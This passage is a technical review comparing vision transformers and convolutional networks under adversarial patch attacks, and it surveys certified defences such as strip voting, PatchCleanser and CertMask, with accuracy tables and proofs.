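*PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) offers some indirect support from a different task. It trained a transformer to find defects in photographs of industrial products and medical scans, using adversarial training against faint changes to the whole image and an added loss term that rewards spreading attention over more tokens. On one collection of product photographs, the network's detection score under attack (the chance, in per cent, of ranking a defective item above a sound one) rose from 60.7 to 71.1, while its score on clean images fell from 89.3 to 88.1. When the term was five times as strong, the scores were only 64.1 under attack and 80.1 on clean images. Too much spreading evidently deprives the network of information it needs, which fits the collapse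 of DETR when its attention became uniform.

### How much of the harm comes from attention

Crafted patches also fool CNNs, which have no attention, so attention can account for only part of the harm. If DeiT-small with fixed mixing weights would be fooled about as often as Mixer, attention accounts for about half of DeiT-small's failures, and the rest come from weaknesses that other networks share.

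Ordinary attacks can divert attention even though their search mostly ignores the attention weights. Every change to the pixels alters the patch's key along with its value, and the attention maps from Gu and colleagues show diverted attention after an ordinary attack. Their attack also ran for up to 10,000 steps, compared with 250 for Lovisotto and colleagues, so it had more time to change attention despite the weak gradient. The success of ordinary attacks, which left the tiny ViT with 0.1% accuracy, is therefore weaker evidence for the value route than it seems.

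In *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) removed the weak part of the gradient by treating the attention weights as constants. They used the base-sized ViT to make faint changes to whole images, then tested the changed images on other networks. The success rate rose from 29.9% with the full gradient to 42.5% without the attention part. They argue that the attention part exploits peculiarities of one model, while changes aimed at the values carry over to others. An attacker who has the target's weights doesn't need attacks to transfer, so the result doesn't contradict Attention-Fool. It shows that a search using only the gradient through the values can find effective attacks, at least when it can alter the whole image.

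High attention to a few tokens is also common in networks that work properly. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes how transformers, even on clean images, give excessive attention to a few tokens with unusually large entries, often in areas with little information. According to *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026), these tokens, called attention sinks, have value vectors close to zero, so they add almost nothing to the tokens that attend to them. A crafted patch differs from an attention sink in what it passes on to other tokens, or in drawing attention away from tokens the network needs.

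One could test this directly by running the attacked image through the network twice, first with the attention weights fixed at what they were for the clean image, then with only the patch's value vectors fixed that way. The first run would measure the damage from the value route alone, and the second would measure the damage from attention alone. The token swap in DETR comes closest, but it restores the attention weights and the value vectors at once.

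## How the ranking of transformers and convolutional networks depends on attack and training

At least four studies have attacked DeiT-small and ResNet-50 with crafted patches, and each network does better in some of them. Which one does better depends on what the attacker is allowed to change, how thoroughly the attacker searches and how the networks were trained. Transformers therefore don't do worse than CNNs under every patch attack, even if a crafted patch does part of its harm by capturing attention. Both networks consistently do far worse against crafted damage than against random damage.

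### An attack built for transformers

Fu and colleagues designed Patch-Fool to exploit attention. The attack adds up the attention weight that each token receives across all heads in the fifth of DeiT's twelve layers and picks the image patch whose token receives the most. It then optimises that patch's pixels for 250 steps. The loss is the ordinary classification loss plus a small multiple of the attention that the patch receives in every layer.

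These two terms can conflict, since a step that draws more attention to the patch may also make the right answer more likely. Let g_c be the gradient of the classification loss and g_a the gradient of the attention term. When their dot product is negative, Patch-Fool replaces g_a with

$$g_a-\frac{g_a\cdot g_c}{\lVert g_c\rVert^2}\,g_c$$

which removes the part of the attention gradient that works against the classification loss. This correction matters a great deal. The plain sum had raised the base-sized DeiT's accuracy under a one-patch attack from 22.1% to 63.5%, whereas the corrected version lowered it to 19.0%. A tester who had tried only the simple sum would have credited the network with more than three times the accuracy it really keeps.

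A ResNet has no attention weights, so the attack on it picks the image patch where the loss is most sensitive to the pixels. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent on 2,500 ImageNet images. The attacks in these results use only the classification loss, so the attention weights affect only the choice of image patch.

| Network | 1 patch, random position | 1 patch, chosen position | 2 patches, chosen positions |
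|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-tiny | 5.21 | 4.01 | 0.12 |
| ResNet-18 | 20.43 | 12.66 | 2.60 |
| DeiT-small | 7.41 | 6.25 | 0.20 |
| ResNet-50 | 31.57 | 24.00 | 6.65 |
| DeiT, base-sized | 24.76 | 22.12 | 1.32 |
| ResNet-152 | 32.09 | 22.64 | 7.41 |

DeiT-small keeps 6.25% accuracy and ResNet-50 keeps 24.00%, the same ranking that Gu and colleagues found. In the largest pair, however, the two networks have nearly the same accuracy under one well-placed patch. Choosing the position lowers the ResNets' accuracy by 8 to 9 points and the DeiTs' by only 1 to 3, so a ResNet's lead depends partly on how carefully the attacker places the patch.

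Gu and colleagues report that even severe natural corruption of four image patches hardly changed the performance of their DeiTs and ResNets. By contrast, one crafted patch removes most of the accuracy of every network in the table.

### Few pixels, or small changes

Patch-Fool can change every pixel in the image patch to any colour. Fu and colleagues also tested two restricted versions, and the ranking of the networks can reverse under both.

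Sparse Patch-Fool limits how many pixels the attacker may change. The attack learns a score and a new colour for each pixel, then changes only the highest-scoring pixels. The table gives the limits as approximate pixel counts, converted from the original percentages of the whole image. An image patch has 256 pixels. The last two columns give robust accuracy in per cent.

| Pixels changed | Where | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 |
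|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | in one image patch | 69.0 | 57.0 |
| 25 | anywhere | 68.4 | 49.2 |
| 150 | in one image patch | 26.8 | 30.7 |
| 150 | anywhere | 14.0 | 0.8 |
| 250 | in one image patch | 7.9 | 24.0 |
| 250 | in 16 image patches | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 250 | anywhere | 3.6 | 0.2 |

With 250 changed pixels, ResNet-50 is well ahead if they all lie in one image patch, and DeiT-small is slightly ahead if they can lie anywhere. Fu and colleagues conclude that the ranking depends on how densely the changes fill each image patch. This fits the way a transformer computes tokens. A few altered pixels change only a few of the 768 numbers behind a token, which leaves the attacker less control over its key and value. (The last two rows also reveal a flaw in the search. An attacker who may change pixels anywhere can always restrict the changes to 16 image patches, so DeiT-small's accuracy should not rise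 from 1.4% to 3.6%.)

Mild Patch-Fool limits how far each pixel value may move. These are the robust accuracies, in per cent, under an attack on one image patch:

| Largest change to a pixel value | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 66.8 | 51.2 |
| 16/255 | 60.6 | 43.7 |
| 32/255 | 45.8 | 35.2 |
| 128/255 | 14.5 | 24.6 |
| No limit | 6.25 | 24.0 |

DeiT-small's accuracy is 16 points higher than ResNet-50's when the perturbation limit is 8/255, but 10 points lower when it is 128/255. Removing the limit entirely lowers ResNet-50's accuracy only slightly from its value at 128/255, but cuts DeiT-small's by more than half. When four image patches are attacked, the order reverses at a lower limit, between 16/255 and 32/255.

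The first row conflicts with the experiment by Gu and colleagues, in which a faint attack on one image patch fooled DeiT-small slightly more often than ResNet-50 (4.1% against 2.9%). Given the networks' clean accuracies, the figures from Fu and colleagues correspond to fooling rates of about 16% for DeiT-small and 33% for ResNet-50. Both rates are higher than in Gu's experiment, ResNet-50's by a much larger factor. One likely reason is training, since Fu and colleagues downloaded the official ResNet-50, while Gu and colleagues retrained theirs with the DeiT recipe. Another is that Patch-Fool chooses its position, which hurts ResNets more. Neither reason explains why the order changes as the limit loosens, because the two networks stay the same throughout.

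DeiT-small also leads when the attacker makes faint changes to the whole image. Fu and colleagues let each pixel value change by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and measured 51.9% accuracy for DeiT-small and 25.4% for ResNet-50 under AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. Bai and colleagues ran AutoAttack at the same limit on networks they had trained to nearly equal accuracy, and found a smaller gap, with 22.1% for DeiT-small and 17.8% for ResNet-50. At a limit of 4/255, both networks' accuracy was zero.

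The ranking among transformers also depends on the attack. Fu and colleagues found that under a different faint whole-image attack with the 0.001 limit, Swin-tiny kept 38.8% accuracy and DeiT-small kept 53.7%. Gu and colleagues found that Swin was more robust than DeiT to a single unrestricted patch. DeiT's global attention thus seems to help against faint changes spread over the image but hurt against a concentrated one.

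### What the training recipe changes

Bai and colleagues compared DeiT-small and ResNet-50 under an attack that pastes pieces of texture onto an image instead of optimising pixels. Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) built it in *PatchAttack* for an attacker who can see only a network's output scores. They first made a dictionary of 30 textures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, using VGG19, a CNN, to describe each class's textures. For each image, a small program then learns by trial and error which piece of texture to paste and where, and adds another if one isn't enough.

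Bai and colleagues allowed up to four pieces covering at most 10% of the image. DeiT-small led by 47.7% to 19.7%, but it had trained with three kinds of augmentation that ResNet-50 lacked. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to the area. MixUp blends two whole images, and RandAug applies random distortions. Bai and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with every combination:

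| Augmentation for ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under texture patches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 19.7 |
| RandAug | 77.5 | 24.3 |
| MixUp | 75.9 | 31.5 |
| RandAug and MixUp | 75.7 | 31.7 |
| MixUp and CutMix | 77.1 | 39.8 |
| All three | 76.4 | 48.6 |
| CutMix | 77.2 | 49.1 |
| RandAug and CutMix | 76.7 | 52.4 |

CutMix alone adds 29 points, presumably because the network learns during training to classify images that contain pasted rectangles. The fairest comparison with DeiT-small uses all three techniques, and there the two networks are nearly level, at 48.6% and 47.7%. With the best combination, ResNet-50 leads by nearly 5 points, and by 5.6 points when the attacker can paste ten pieces instead of four. The experiment doesn't show how DeiT-small would do without CutMix, or with augmentations chosen to suit it.

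The texture attack is fairly weak in this form. In the original tests by Yang and colleagues, it reduced an ordinary ResNet50 to 0.3% accuracy with up to four pieces that each covered 4% of the image. Textures derived from a CNN may also suit CNNs better as targets. (If so, the reason is probably not that CNNs rely too much on texture, because a network trained to recognise shapes did no better, at 0.5%.)

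Both this study and the one by Gu and colleagues trained the CNN with the transformer's augmentation, so comparing their results separates the effect of the attack from that of training. The networks were equally robust to pasted textures, but when Gu and colleagues optimised every pixel of a single image patch, they fooled DeiT-small twice as often as ResNet50. Most of DeiT-small's disadvantage therefore appears only when an attacker can use gradients to set the pixels.

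Even this weaker attack does more harm than random damage. DeiT-small has 47.7% accuracy under the attack, which covers at most a tenth of the image, whereas Naseer and colleagues found that it kept about 70% with a random half of the image missing. The gap is smaller for older CNNs, which lose about half of their accuracy when a random tenth of the squares is missing, while ordinary ResNet-50 loses about three quarters under the textures. These comparisons are rough because the networks were trained differently.

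### The lead on natural corruption

Bai and colleagues could not close the gap on ImageNet-C the same way. DeiT-small had a mean corruption error of 48.0 (lower is better), and ResNet-50 had 57.9. Adopting the transformer's full recipe, including its optimiser, brought ResNet-50 to 55.6. The best combination they found, which used RandAug and MixUp, brought it to 52.3. Training both networks three times as long left a similar gap, with DeiT-small at 42.8 and ResNet-50 at 50.3. Even a ResNet-101, with about twice as many parameters as DeiT-small, reached only 45.8.

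Bai and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 to imitate DeiT-small's outputs. It was nearly as accurate as DeiT-small on clean images, but its corruption error was 54.2. A DeiT-small trained to imitate a ResNet-50 had a corruption error of 49.3, far lower than its teacher's. They concluded that the transformer's advantage comes from its architecture.

Training ResNet-50 with both RandAug and CutMix raised its accuracy under texture patches by 33 points but hardly changed its error on natural corruption, which was 56.3 with them and 56.9 without. A change in training can therefore greatly improve a network's resistance to one kind of damage with little effect on its resistance to the other.

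Some of the same researchers later overturned the conclusion about architecture in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022). They trained all their networks with the DeiT recipe and changed the design of the CNN. They cut the image into separate blocks in the first layer, as a ViT does, used larger filters, and removed some of the activation and normalisation layers. The improved CNN, which had no attention, had a corruption error of 42.3, slightly better than DeiT-small's 42.8. In one design, cutting the image into 16×16 blocks alone reduced the error from 47.7 to 42.5, although it also lowered clean accuracy from 80.0% to 77.9%. The transformer's lead on natural corruption therefore holds over ResNet and similar designs, but not over every CNN.

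### A more thorough search

Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, searched for adversarial patches much more thoroughly than Patch-Fool does. For each of 1,000 images, they tried a 16×16 patch in all 196 positions aligned with the grid and in 169 unaligned positions, each centred on a corner where four grid cells meet, so that the patch covers a quarter of each cell. They optimised the patch for 20 steps at every position, then for another 480 steps at each of the 20% of positions with the highest loss.

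The attack used a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. It maximised the margin loss, the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. The network misclassifies the image when this loss is above zero.

Under this attack, DeiT-small kept 0.0% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 1.2%, so ResNet-50's lead fell from 18 points under Patch-Fool to about one. The test images differed, but that can't account for a change of this size. The attack is stronger partly because it tries more positions, which matters most against ResNets, and partly because of its optimiser. In the test by Lovisotto and colleagues, the base-sized DeiT kept 13.1% accuracy with the patch fixed in the top-left corner. Croce and Hein reduced this to 0% without moving the patch.

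A third network, XCiT-small, did best, with 4.1%. XCiT is a transformer that computes attention between feature channels instead of between image patches, and uses convolutions to pass information between neighbouring patches. An attacker therefore can't capture its attention in the way described for DeiT. Croce and Hein take the result as evidence that transformer-based designs aren't necessarily more vulnerable to patches than CNNs. The ranking hardly matters in practice, since an attacker with this much freedom defeats all three networks on at least 95% of images.

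The search also shows why alignment with the grid can seem important when measured by loss but irrelevant when measured by accuracy. On DeiT-small, aligned patches reached much higher losses than unaligned ones, yet both kinds reduced accuracy to zero. If the best aligned patch produced a margin of 30 and the best unaligned patch a margin of 3, the network would be wrong in both cases, and the larger margin would cause no further errors. On XCiT-small, the losses showed no particular difference, and unaligned patches reduced accuracy further, to 4.9% compared with 6.7% for aligned ones.

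This is compatible with the drop in DeiT-small's fooling rate from 61.5% to 47.9% when Gu and colleagues stopped aligning their patches. They measured success at a typical position, where a higher loss often determines whether the model's answer changes. An attacker who can try hundreds of positions needs only one that works, and DeiT-small nearly always has one, whether or not the patches are aligned.

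### After adversarial training

Croce and Hein ran the same patch attack on adversarially trained networks. These networks were trained on images with faint changes of up to 4/255 across the whole image, and no patches. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 1,000 images under patch attacks and three other kinds of attack. In the frame attack, the attacker can fill a border two pixels wide, about 3.5% of the image, with any colours.

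| Network | Clean | Faint, whole image | 100 pixels anywhere | 16×16 patch | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 68.2 | 36.7 | 5.7 | 14.5 | 19.7 |
| DeiT-small | 66.4 | 35.6 | 24.5 | 21.4 | 25.8 |
| XCiT-small | 72.8 | 41.7 | 20.8 | 18.7 | 21.6 |
| ConvNeXt, tiny | 70.7 | 46.2 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 18.7 |

Every adversarially trained network with an ordinarily trained counterpart in the earlier test resists patches better than that counterpart did. DeiT-small is now 7 points ahead of ResNet-50. But ConvNeXt, which is also a CNN, does as well as DeiT-small, as the half-point difference between them is well within the sampling error of more than a point. Whether adversarial training appears to favour transformers therefore depends on which CNN they are compared with.

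The ranking of the networks also differs between columns. ConvNeXt is 11 points ahead of DeiT-small against faint changes, level with it against patches and 7 points behind it against frames. ResNet-50 and DeiT-small are almost equal against the faint changes they trained on, but nearly 19 points apart when the attacker may change 100 pixels anywhere. Robustness to the attack used in training is therefore a poor predictor of robustness to patches.

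Small design details can decide these comparisons. When Bai and colleagues first applied adversarial training, ResNet-50 kept 26.4% accuracy under AutoAttack and DeiT-small kept 35.5%. They then replaced ResNet-50's activation function, the non-linear step between its layers, with the one DeiT uses. ResNet-50 normally uses ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and has a sharp corner there, while DeiT uses GELU, which is smooth. With GELU, ResNet-50 also reached 35.5%, closing the 9-point gap that had looked like an advantage of attention over convolution.

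In Fu and colleagues' experiments with smaller networks, adversarial training narrowed the gap between DeiT-tiny and ResNet-18 but did not reverse it. Under Patch-Fool with one patch, DeiT-tiny's accuracy rose from 4.0% to 22.5% and ResNet-18's from 12.7% to 23.5%. With two patches, ResNet-18 remained ahead, with 11.6% accuracy to DeiT-tiny's 6.3%. The training lowered clean accuracy by 6 points for DeiT-tiny and nearly 12 for ResNet-18. It helped far more against the kind of faint changes used in training than against patches. Under changes of up to 2/255, DeiT-tiny's accuracy rose from 0.1% to 41.8%.

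Adversarial training also changes where the networks are vulnerable. Croce and Hein mapped the loss at every patch position and found that it was highest on distinctive features of the object in adversarially trained networks, but not in ordinary ones. An attacker therefore has to interfere more with the image's content to fool an adversarially trained network.

### Patches made for another network

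All the gradient attacks above assume that the attacker has the network's weights. An attacker without them can optimise a patch on another network and hope that it transfers. In tests by Gu and colleagues, 16×16-pixel patches optimised for a single image fooled a different network at most 2.2% of the time. A universal patch might transfer better, because it is optimised over many images and can't rely on the details of one.

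The patches in *The Unseen Adversaries* came from a public collection that other researchers had optimised against three CNNs, including ResNet-18. They reduced ResNet-18 from 76.1% accuracy to 29.8%. They also worked fairly well on CNNs outside that group, reducing VGG-16 from 78.3% to 46.5% and ResNet-50 from 82.7% to 60.9%. But the base-sized ViT lost only 2.4 points, from 85.1% to 82.7%, and Swin lost 2.0. A benchmark built from these patches would rank transformers far above CNNs, although it never attacks a transformer with a patch made for one. The ranking holds only for an attacker who has just those patches. (Adding noise as well brought the ViT down to between 63% and 68%, but the study gives no accuracies for noise alone, so the patches' share of that drop is unknown.)

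In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025) included a patch of random noise as a control, which most transfer studies lack. They tested six CNNs and one transformer, SegFormer, all of which label every pixel of a street scene. For each network they optimised a universal patch on 2,975 training images and placed it in the centre of new images, where it covered about 2% of the picture. The table gives results for four of the networks, scored by how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones (100 is perfect).

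| Network | Random patch | Patches made for the other networks | Patch made for this network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer (transformer) | 81.2 | 81.0–81.1 | 44.9 |
| BiSeNetV2 (CNN) | 68.4 | 68.4–68.6 | 29.9 |
| PIDNet-L (CNN) | 90.0 | 89.8–90.0 | 79.1 |
| ICNet (CNN) | 65.6 | 65.4–65.6 | 62.0 |

A patch made for the network under attack does more harm than random noise in all seven cases, but a patch made for another network does practically no more harm than noise, even when both networks are CNNs of the same family. The size of this difference depends little on the type of network, since the most and least affected networks are both CNNs. But architecture seemed to affect how the damage spreads. Shekhar and colleagues found that a patch's effects stayed local in the CNNs but not in SegFormer.

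These patches transferred less well than the ones in the public collection, possibly because Shekhar and colleagues optimised each patch against a single network. Optimising against several networks at once favours patterns that affect all of them, but Yang and colleagues point out that the original adversarial patches by Brown and colleagues, trained on four networks, rarely fooled a fifth network if they covered less than 10% of the image.

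The study by Cools and colleagues only appears to contradict these findings. They tested four ViTs, including DINOv3, and describe their success rates of 40% to 99.97% as evidence that adversarial patches transfer from CNNs to transformers, but they mainly transferred the attack method. They took a procedure designed to hide people from CNN detectors, adapted its loss to classification, and ran a separate optimisation for each ViT, for between 3,000 and 5,300 steps. Their success rates are therefore for attacks on networks whose weights the attacker has.

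The attack was also much easier than that of Gu and colleagues, because the patches covered 30% to 60% of the image, roughly 60 to 120 times the area of one image patch, and had to change only a choice between "person" and "no person". However, they had to work on many images and at random positions. Cools and colleagues optimised them over 5,000 pictures while varying the patches' rotation, scale, brightness and simulated fabric creases. This kind of training makes a patch less dependent on any single image, whereas patches optimised for one image usually fail when moved by one pixel.

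The study tests no CNN, so it can't rank the two architectures. It also has no random patch of the same size, so it can't show how much of the attack's success comes from covering up the person. The 65% success rate for DINOv3 is also uncertain because it counts every person the network misses, and in one test without patches the network already missed 31% of them. A second table gives it 94% accuracy without the patch, which is hard to reconcile with the first. The paper does illustrate one transfer between two ViTs with different pre-training, but only with a single picture, in which a patch made for one lowered the other's confidence in "person" from 99% to 30%.

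Poor transfer between architectures could still aid defence. *In Transformer We Trust?* suggests combining a ViT with BiT, the large CNN, because one change to an image is unlikely to fool both. This should help against an attacker who doesn't know which networks are used. An attacker who has both sets of weights can optimise a single patch against both, and low transfer rates don't show how well that would work.

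## Turning tolerance of missing patches into protection

An attacker who has DeiT-small's weights and can put a patch anywhere in the image can reduce the network's accuracy to zero with one patch, even though it recognises most pictures with half of their patches missing. A defender can use that tolerance by deleting parts of the image before the network classifies it. If the deleted region contains the whole adversarial patch, the patch's pattern no longer matters, because what remains is identical to the clean picture with the same region deleted. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the deletions have to cover every possible position. A 32×32-pixel patch has only about 37,000 possible positions in a 224×224 image, but it can hold far more patterns than could ever be checked.

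Researchers usually measure such a defence by its certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a proof shows that no patch within the stated limits can change the correct answer. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a network's robust accuracy, while an attack can establish only an upper bound.

### A vote over strips

In *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021) applied derandomised smoothing, a defence previously used with CNNs, to transformers. The defence makes 224 copies of the image and blacks out all but one vertical strip in each, 19 pixels wide in the main experiments. Each strip starts at a different column, and a strip that runs off the right-hand edge continues on the left. The network classifies every copy, and the class with the most votes is the answer. Each copy shows only 8.5% of the image, so Salman and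 colleagues first fine-tuned their networks on such strips.

A transformer can skip the black area by dropping every token whose image patch is completely black. A 19-pixel strip usually touches two of the grid's 14 columns, so 28 of the 196 tokens remain. Dropping the others hardly changes the accuracy and saves a lot of time. The base-sized ViT took 31.5 seconds to classify 1,024 images this way, while ResNet-50, a much smaller network, took 149.5 seconds because it had to process the black pixels too.

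The guarantee comes from counting the strips that a patch can touch. Suppose the patch is m pixels wide and starts at column c. A strip of width b touches it only if the strip starts between column c − b + 1 and column c + m − 1. The number of affected strips is therefore at most

$$\Delta=m+b-1$$

The remaining strips contain no pixel of the patch, so their votes are the same as for the clean image. In the worst case, all Δ affected strips had voted for the winning class and the attacker switches them all to the runner-up. The winner then loses Δ votes and the runner-up gains Δ, which shrinks the lead by 2Δ. If n₁ and n₂ are the two vote counts on the clean image, the answer is safe whenever

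$$n_1-n_2>2\Delta$$

A 32×32 patch covers about 2% of the image. With strips 19 pixels wide, it touches at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of them, so the lead has to exceed 100 votes. If the vote is 170 to 40, even the worst attack leaves the winner ahead by 120 to 90. If the vote is 150 to 60, the worst case is a defeat by 100 to 110, so the defence can't certify the image. A successful patch still may not exist, because the attacker would need one pattern that controls all 50 strips at once, and some of those strips contain only a single column of the patch.

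(The height of the patch doesn't appear in the formula. Since the strips run from top to bottom, the guarantee also covers a bar 32 pixels wide and as tall as the picture.)

Salman and colleagues compared transformers with ResNets of similar or larger size. The table gives their ImageNet results in per cent, with 19-pixel strips.

| Network | Clean accuracy with the defence | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
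|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 51.5 | 22.8 | 18.3 | 15.3 |
| ViT, small | 63.5 | 36.8 | 31.6 | 27.9 |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 61.4 | 33.3 | 28.1 | 24.1 |
| ViT, base | 69.3 | 43.8 | 38.3 | 34.3 |

The transformers do better in both pairs, as expected from their tolerance of missing patches, but the strip width exaggerates the difference. When Salman and colleagues trained and tested ResNet-50 with strips 37 pixels wide, its certified accuracy against a 2% patch rose from 18% to 27%, about 6 points below the small ViT's. More than half of the original gap therefore came from using strips too narrow for the CNN.

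The defence also lowers accuracy on clean images, from 81.7% to 69.3% for the base-sized ViT. Using 37-pixel strips at test time raises it to 73.2%. The required lead then grows to 136 votes, but the network classifies the wider strips more reliably, and certified accuracy against a 2% patch stays at 38.2%. Speed is easier to recover than clean accuracy. Using only every tenth strip, the defence classifies 1,024 images in 3.2 seconds, and certified accuracy is still 36.9%.

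### Two rounds of masks

The strips hide more than 90% of the picture, far more than is needed to remove a small patch. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) instead hides only a little at a time. Against a 32×32 patch, it uses 36 square masks, each 64 pixels wide, in a 6×6 grid with steps of at most 33 pixels. The masks overlap enough that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is placed.

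If the defender simply took a majority vote over the 36 masked pictures, the attacker would usually win, because most masks leave the patch visible. PatchCleanser therefore works in two rounds:

1. It classifies the picture under each of the 36 masks. If all the predictions agree, it returns that class.
2. If they disagree, it examines each prediction that differs from the majority. It keeps the mask that led to that prediction, adds each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask, and classifies the results. If all of these agree with the dissenting prediction, it returns that class. If no dissenter passes, it returns the majority class.

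The proof assumes that the network classifies the clean image correctly with any one or two of the masks applied. If an attacker adds a patch, at least one mask covers it, and the masked image is the same as it would be without the attack. The prediction under that mask is therefore correct, so the first-round predictions can't all be the same wrong class.

The second round can't confirm a wrong class either. A wrong dissenting prediction must come from a mask that leaves some of the patch visible. One of the second masks then covers the patch, and the prediction under that pair of masks is correct, so the second-round predictions don't all agree on the wrong class.

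The remaining case is the fallback, where the majority class might be wrong. If it is, the correct class is among the minority predictions. When one mask covers the patch, adding any second mask still gives the correct class, so PatchCleanser returns that class before reaching the fallback.

To certify an image, a tester only has to check the assumption by classifying 666 masked versions of the clean picture (36 with one mask and 630 with two). The test involves no attack and measures tolerance of missing patches at every combination of mask positions rather than a random sample.

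With a base-sized ViT, PatchCleanser certifies 62.1% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image. Its clean accuracy is 83.9%, less than a percentage point below that of the undefended network. With a ResNet, it certifies 53.0% of images and has a clean accuracy of 81.6%. Both networks do far better with PatchCleanser than with strips, mainly because its two masks hide at most 16% of the image. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) surveyed earlier work and likewise found that masking had overtaken voting for certifying a single predicted class.

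These guarantees require extra computation. PatchCleanser took an average of 672 milliseconds per image with 36 masks. A version with fewer, larger masks took 79 milliseconds but certified only 44.3% of images. *PatchCURE* (2023) describes a three-way trade-off between certified robustness, clean accuracy and computation, and offers settings for balancing them.

Certified accuracy also depends on the threat model. The defender has to estimate the patch's size in advance, and the proof fails if the patch is too big for the masks. Overestimating is safer, but certified accuracy falls as the masks grow, to 46.1% for a 64×64 patch and 20.5% for a 112×112 patch. On a sample of 500 images, the defence certified 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the picture, but only 49.8% against any rectangle of the same area. It certified 45.8% against two 1% squares, compared with 63.2% against one square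 covering 2%. Two patches are harder to defend against because removing them takes two masks, so the network has to be right under every combination of four masks.

Detecting a patch is easier to certify than classifying the image correctly despite it. Minority Reports, an older masking defence, only raises an alarm when it detects a possible patch, and its certified accuracy for detection reached up to 74.3% in Xiang and colleagues' tests. However, an attacker who only wants to stop the system from giving answers can trigger the alarm at will.

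### The best figures of 2025 and 2026

In *PatchDEMUX*, Jacob, Xiang and Mittal (2025) still described PatchCleanser as the state of the art for images with a single label. They extended it to images with several labels by treating each label as a separate yes-or-no question.

Later that year, *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported a higher certified accuracy of 75.5% against a 2% patch on ImageNet, with 84.5% clean accuracy. It uses a single round of masks 48 pixels wide, arranged so that six of them each fully cover the patch wherever it is. If all the predictions agree, CertMask returns that class. If they disagree and one class has exactly six votes, it returns that class, presumably because those votes should come from the six masks that covered the patch. Otherwise it returns the majority class.

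The paper's four theorems concern the number and placement of the masks, but none proves that the voting rule returns the correct class. An attacker who knows the rule could in principle get around it. The paper's formula gives 1,176 masks in this setting. Suppose the six covering masks give the correct class, "dog". If the attacker finds a patch that makes one more masked picture come out as "dog" and the other 1,169 as "cat", no class has exactly six votes, and the defence returns "cat". Such a patch may not exist for a particular image and network, but a certificate has to rule it out, as PatchCleanser's second round does.

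The 75.5% is therefore not comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1%. The best figure backed by a complete proof appears to be the 64.9% that Lyu and colleagues list for a version of PatchCleanser with additional training on partly covered images. (CertMask's 1,176 masked pictures are also more than the 666 different ones that PatchCleanser can need, although Lyu and colleagues present CertMask as the faster method.)

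ImageNet suits masking because most objects are recognisable from several of their parts. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to 2,000 photographs of German road signs. Their ResNet-50 classified 99.2% of the photographs correctly, but the defence certified only 4.8% against a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. A sign's class depends on a small symbol in the middle, which a single mask can hide. On a smaller CNN, each of the four central masks raised the error rate to between 50% and 59%, and the defence certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs, because 30, 50 and 80 look alike once the digits are hidden.

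Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on signs covered by pairs of the defence's own masks, with extra weight on the central ones. They left the defence unchanged, so the proof still applies. Certified accuracy rose to 60.0% for ResNet-50 and from 1.7% to 53.5% for the smaller CNN. Clean accuracy with the defence fell from 96.1% to 93.7% for ResNet-50.

Certified accuracy is also measured on clean test images with known labels, whereas a deployed system receives unlabelled images that may already contain a patch. Such a system could certify an image by checking that every masked prediction matches the unmasked one. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, prove that if the earlier masking defences can certify an image when it is clean, the image will always fail this check once a patch fools the network, because the mask that covers the patch restores the original prediction.

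For attacked pictures, MRCert searches for one mask after which the prediction stays the same under any three further masks. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy on attacked pictures with 16-pixel patches was 35.1%, while PatchCURE certified none. The guarantee assumes that the picture contains at most one patch. The network also has to tolerate four masks at once instead of two.

### Training on damage

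A simpler idea is to train the network on damaged images and leave out the masking at test time. Saxena and colleagues ran a small test of this in the road-sign experiment, attacking their networks without PatchCleanser, using patches optimised for each one. Training on masked images raised ResNet-50's accuracy under attack from 76.6% to 80.7% but lowered the smaller CNN's from 76.1% to 70.0%. The same training greatly improved both networks' certified accuracy, so most of the protection it provides depends on the masks the defender applies at test time.

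The kind of damage matters too. Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023), in *Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity to Patch Corruptions*, illustrate this with one picture and a small version of RVT, a transformer designed for robustness. They changed the same randomly chosen 10% of the image patches in several ways and recorded the network's confidence in the correct class:

| Change to 10% of the image patches | Confidence in the correct class |
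|---|---|
| None | 63.8% |
| Noise added at the highest ImageNet-C severity | about 61% |
| Content replaced completely by random noise | 17.3% |
| Adversarial change, five gradient steps | 3.1% |

Guo and colleagues explain that added noise leaves most of a patch's content intact, so the network can still relate the patch to its neighbours. Training on added noise would therefore expose the network to very little of what an attacker can do. Replacing the content lowered confidence by 46.5 points according to the figures, though their text says 56.5%. This drop was measured on a single picture, so it proves little about typical behaviour. Over many ImageNet images, replacing 10% of the patches with noise gave accuracies from about 60% to 75%, depending on which patches they replaced.

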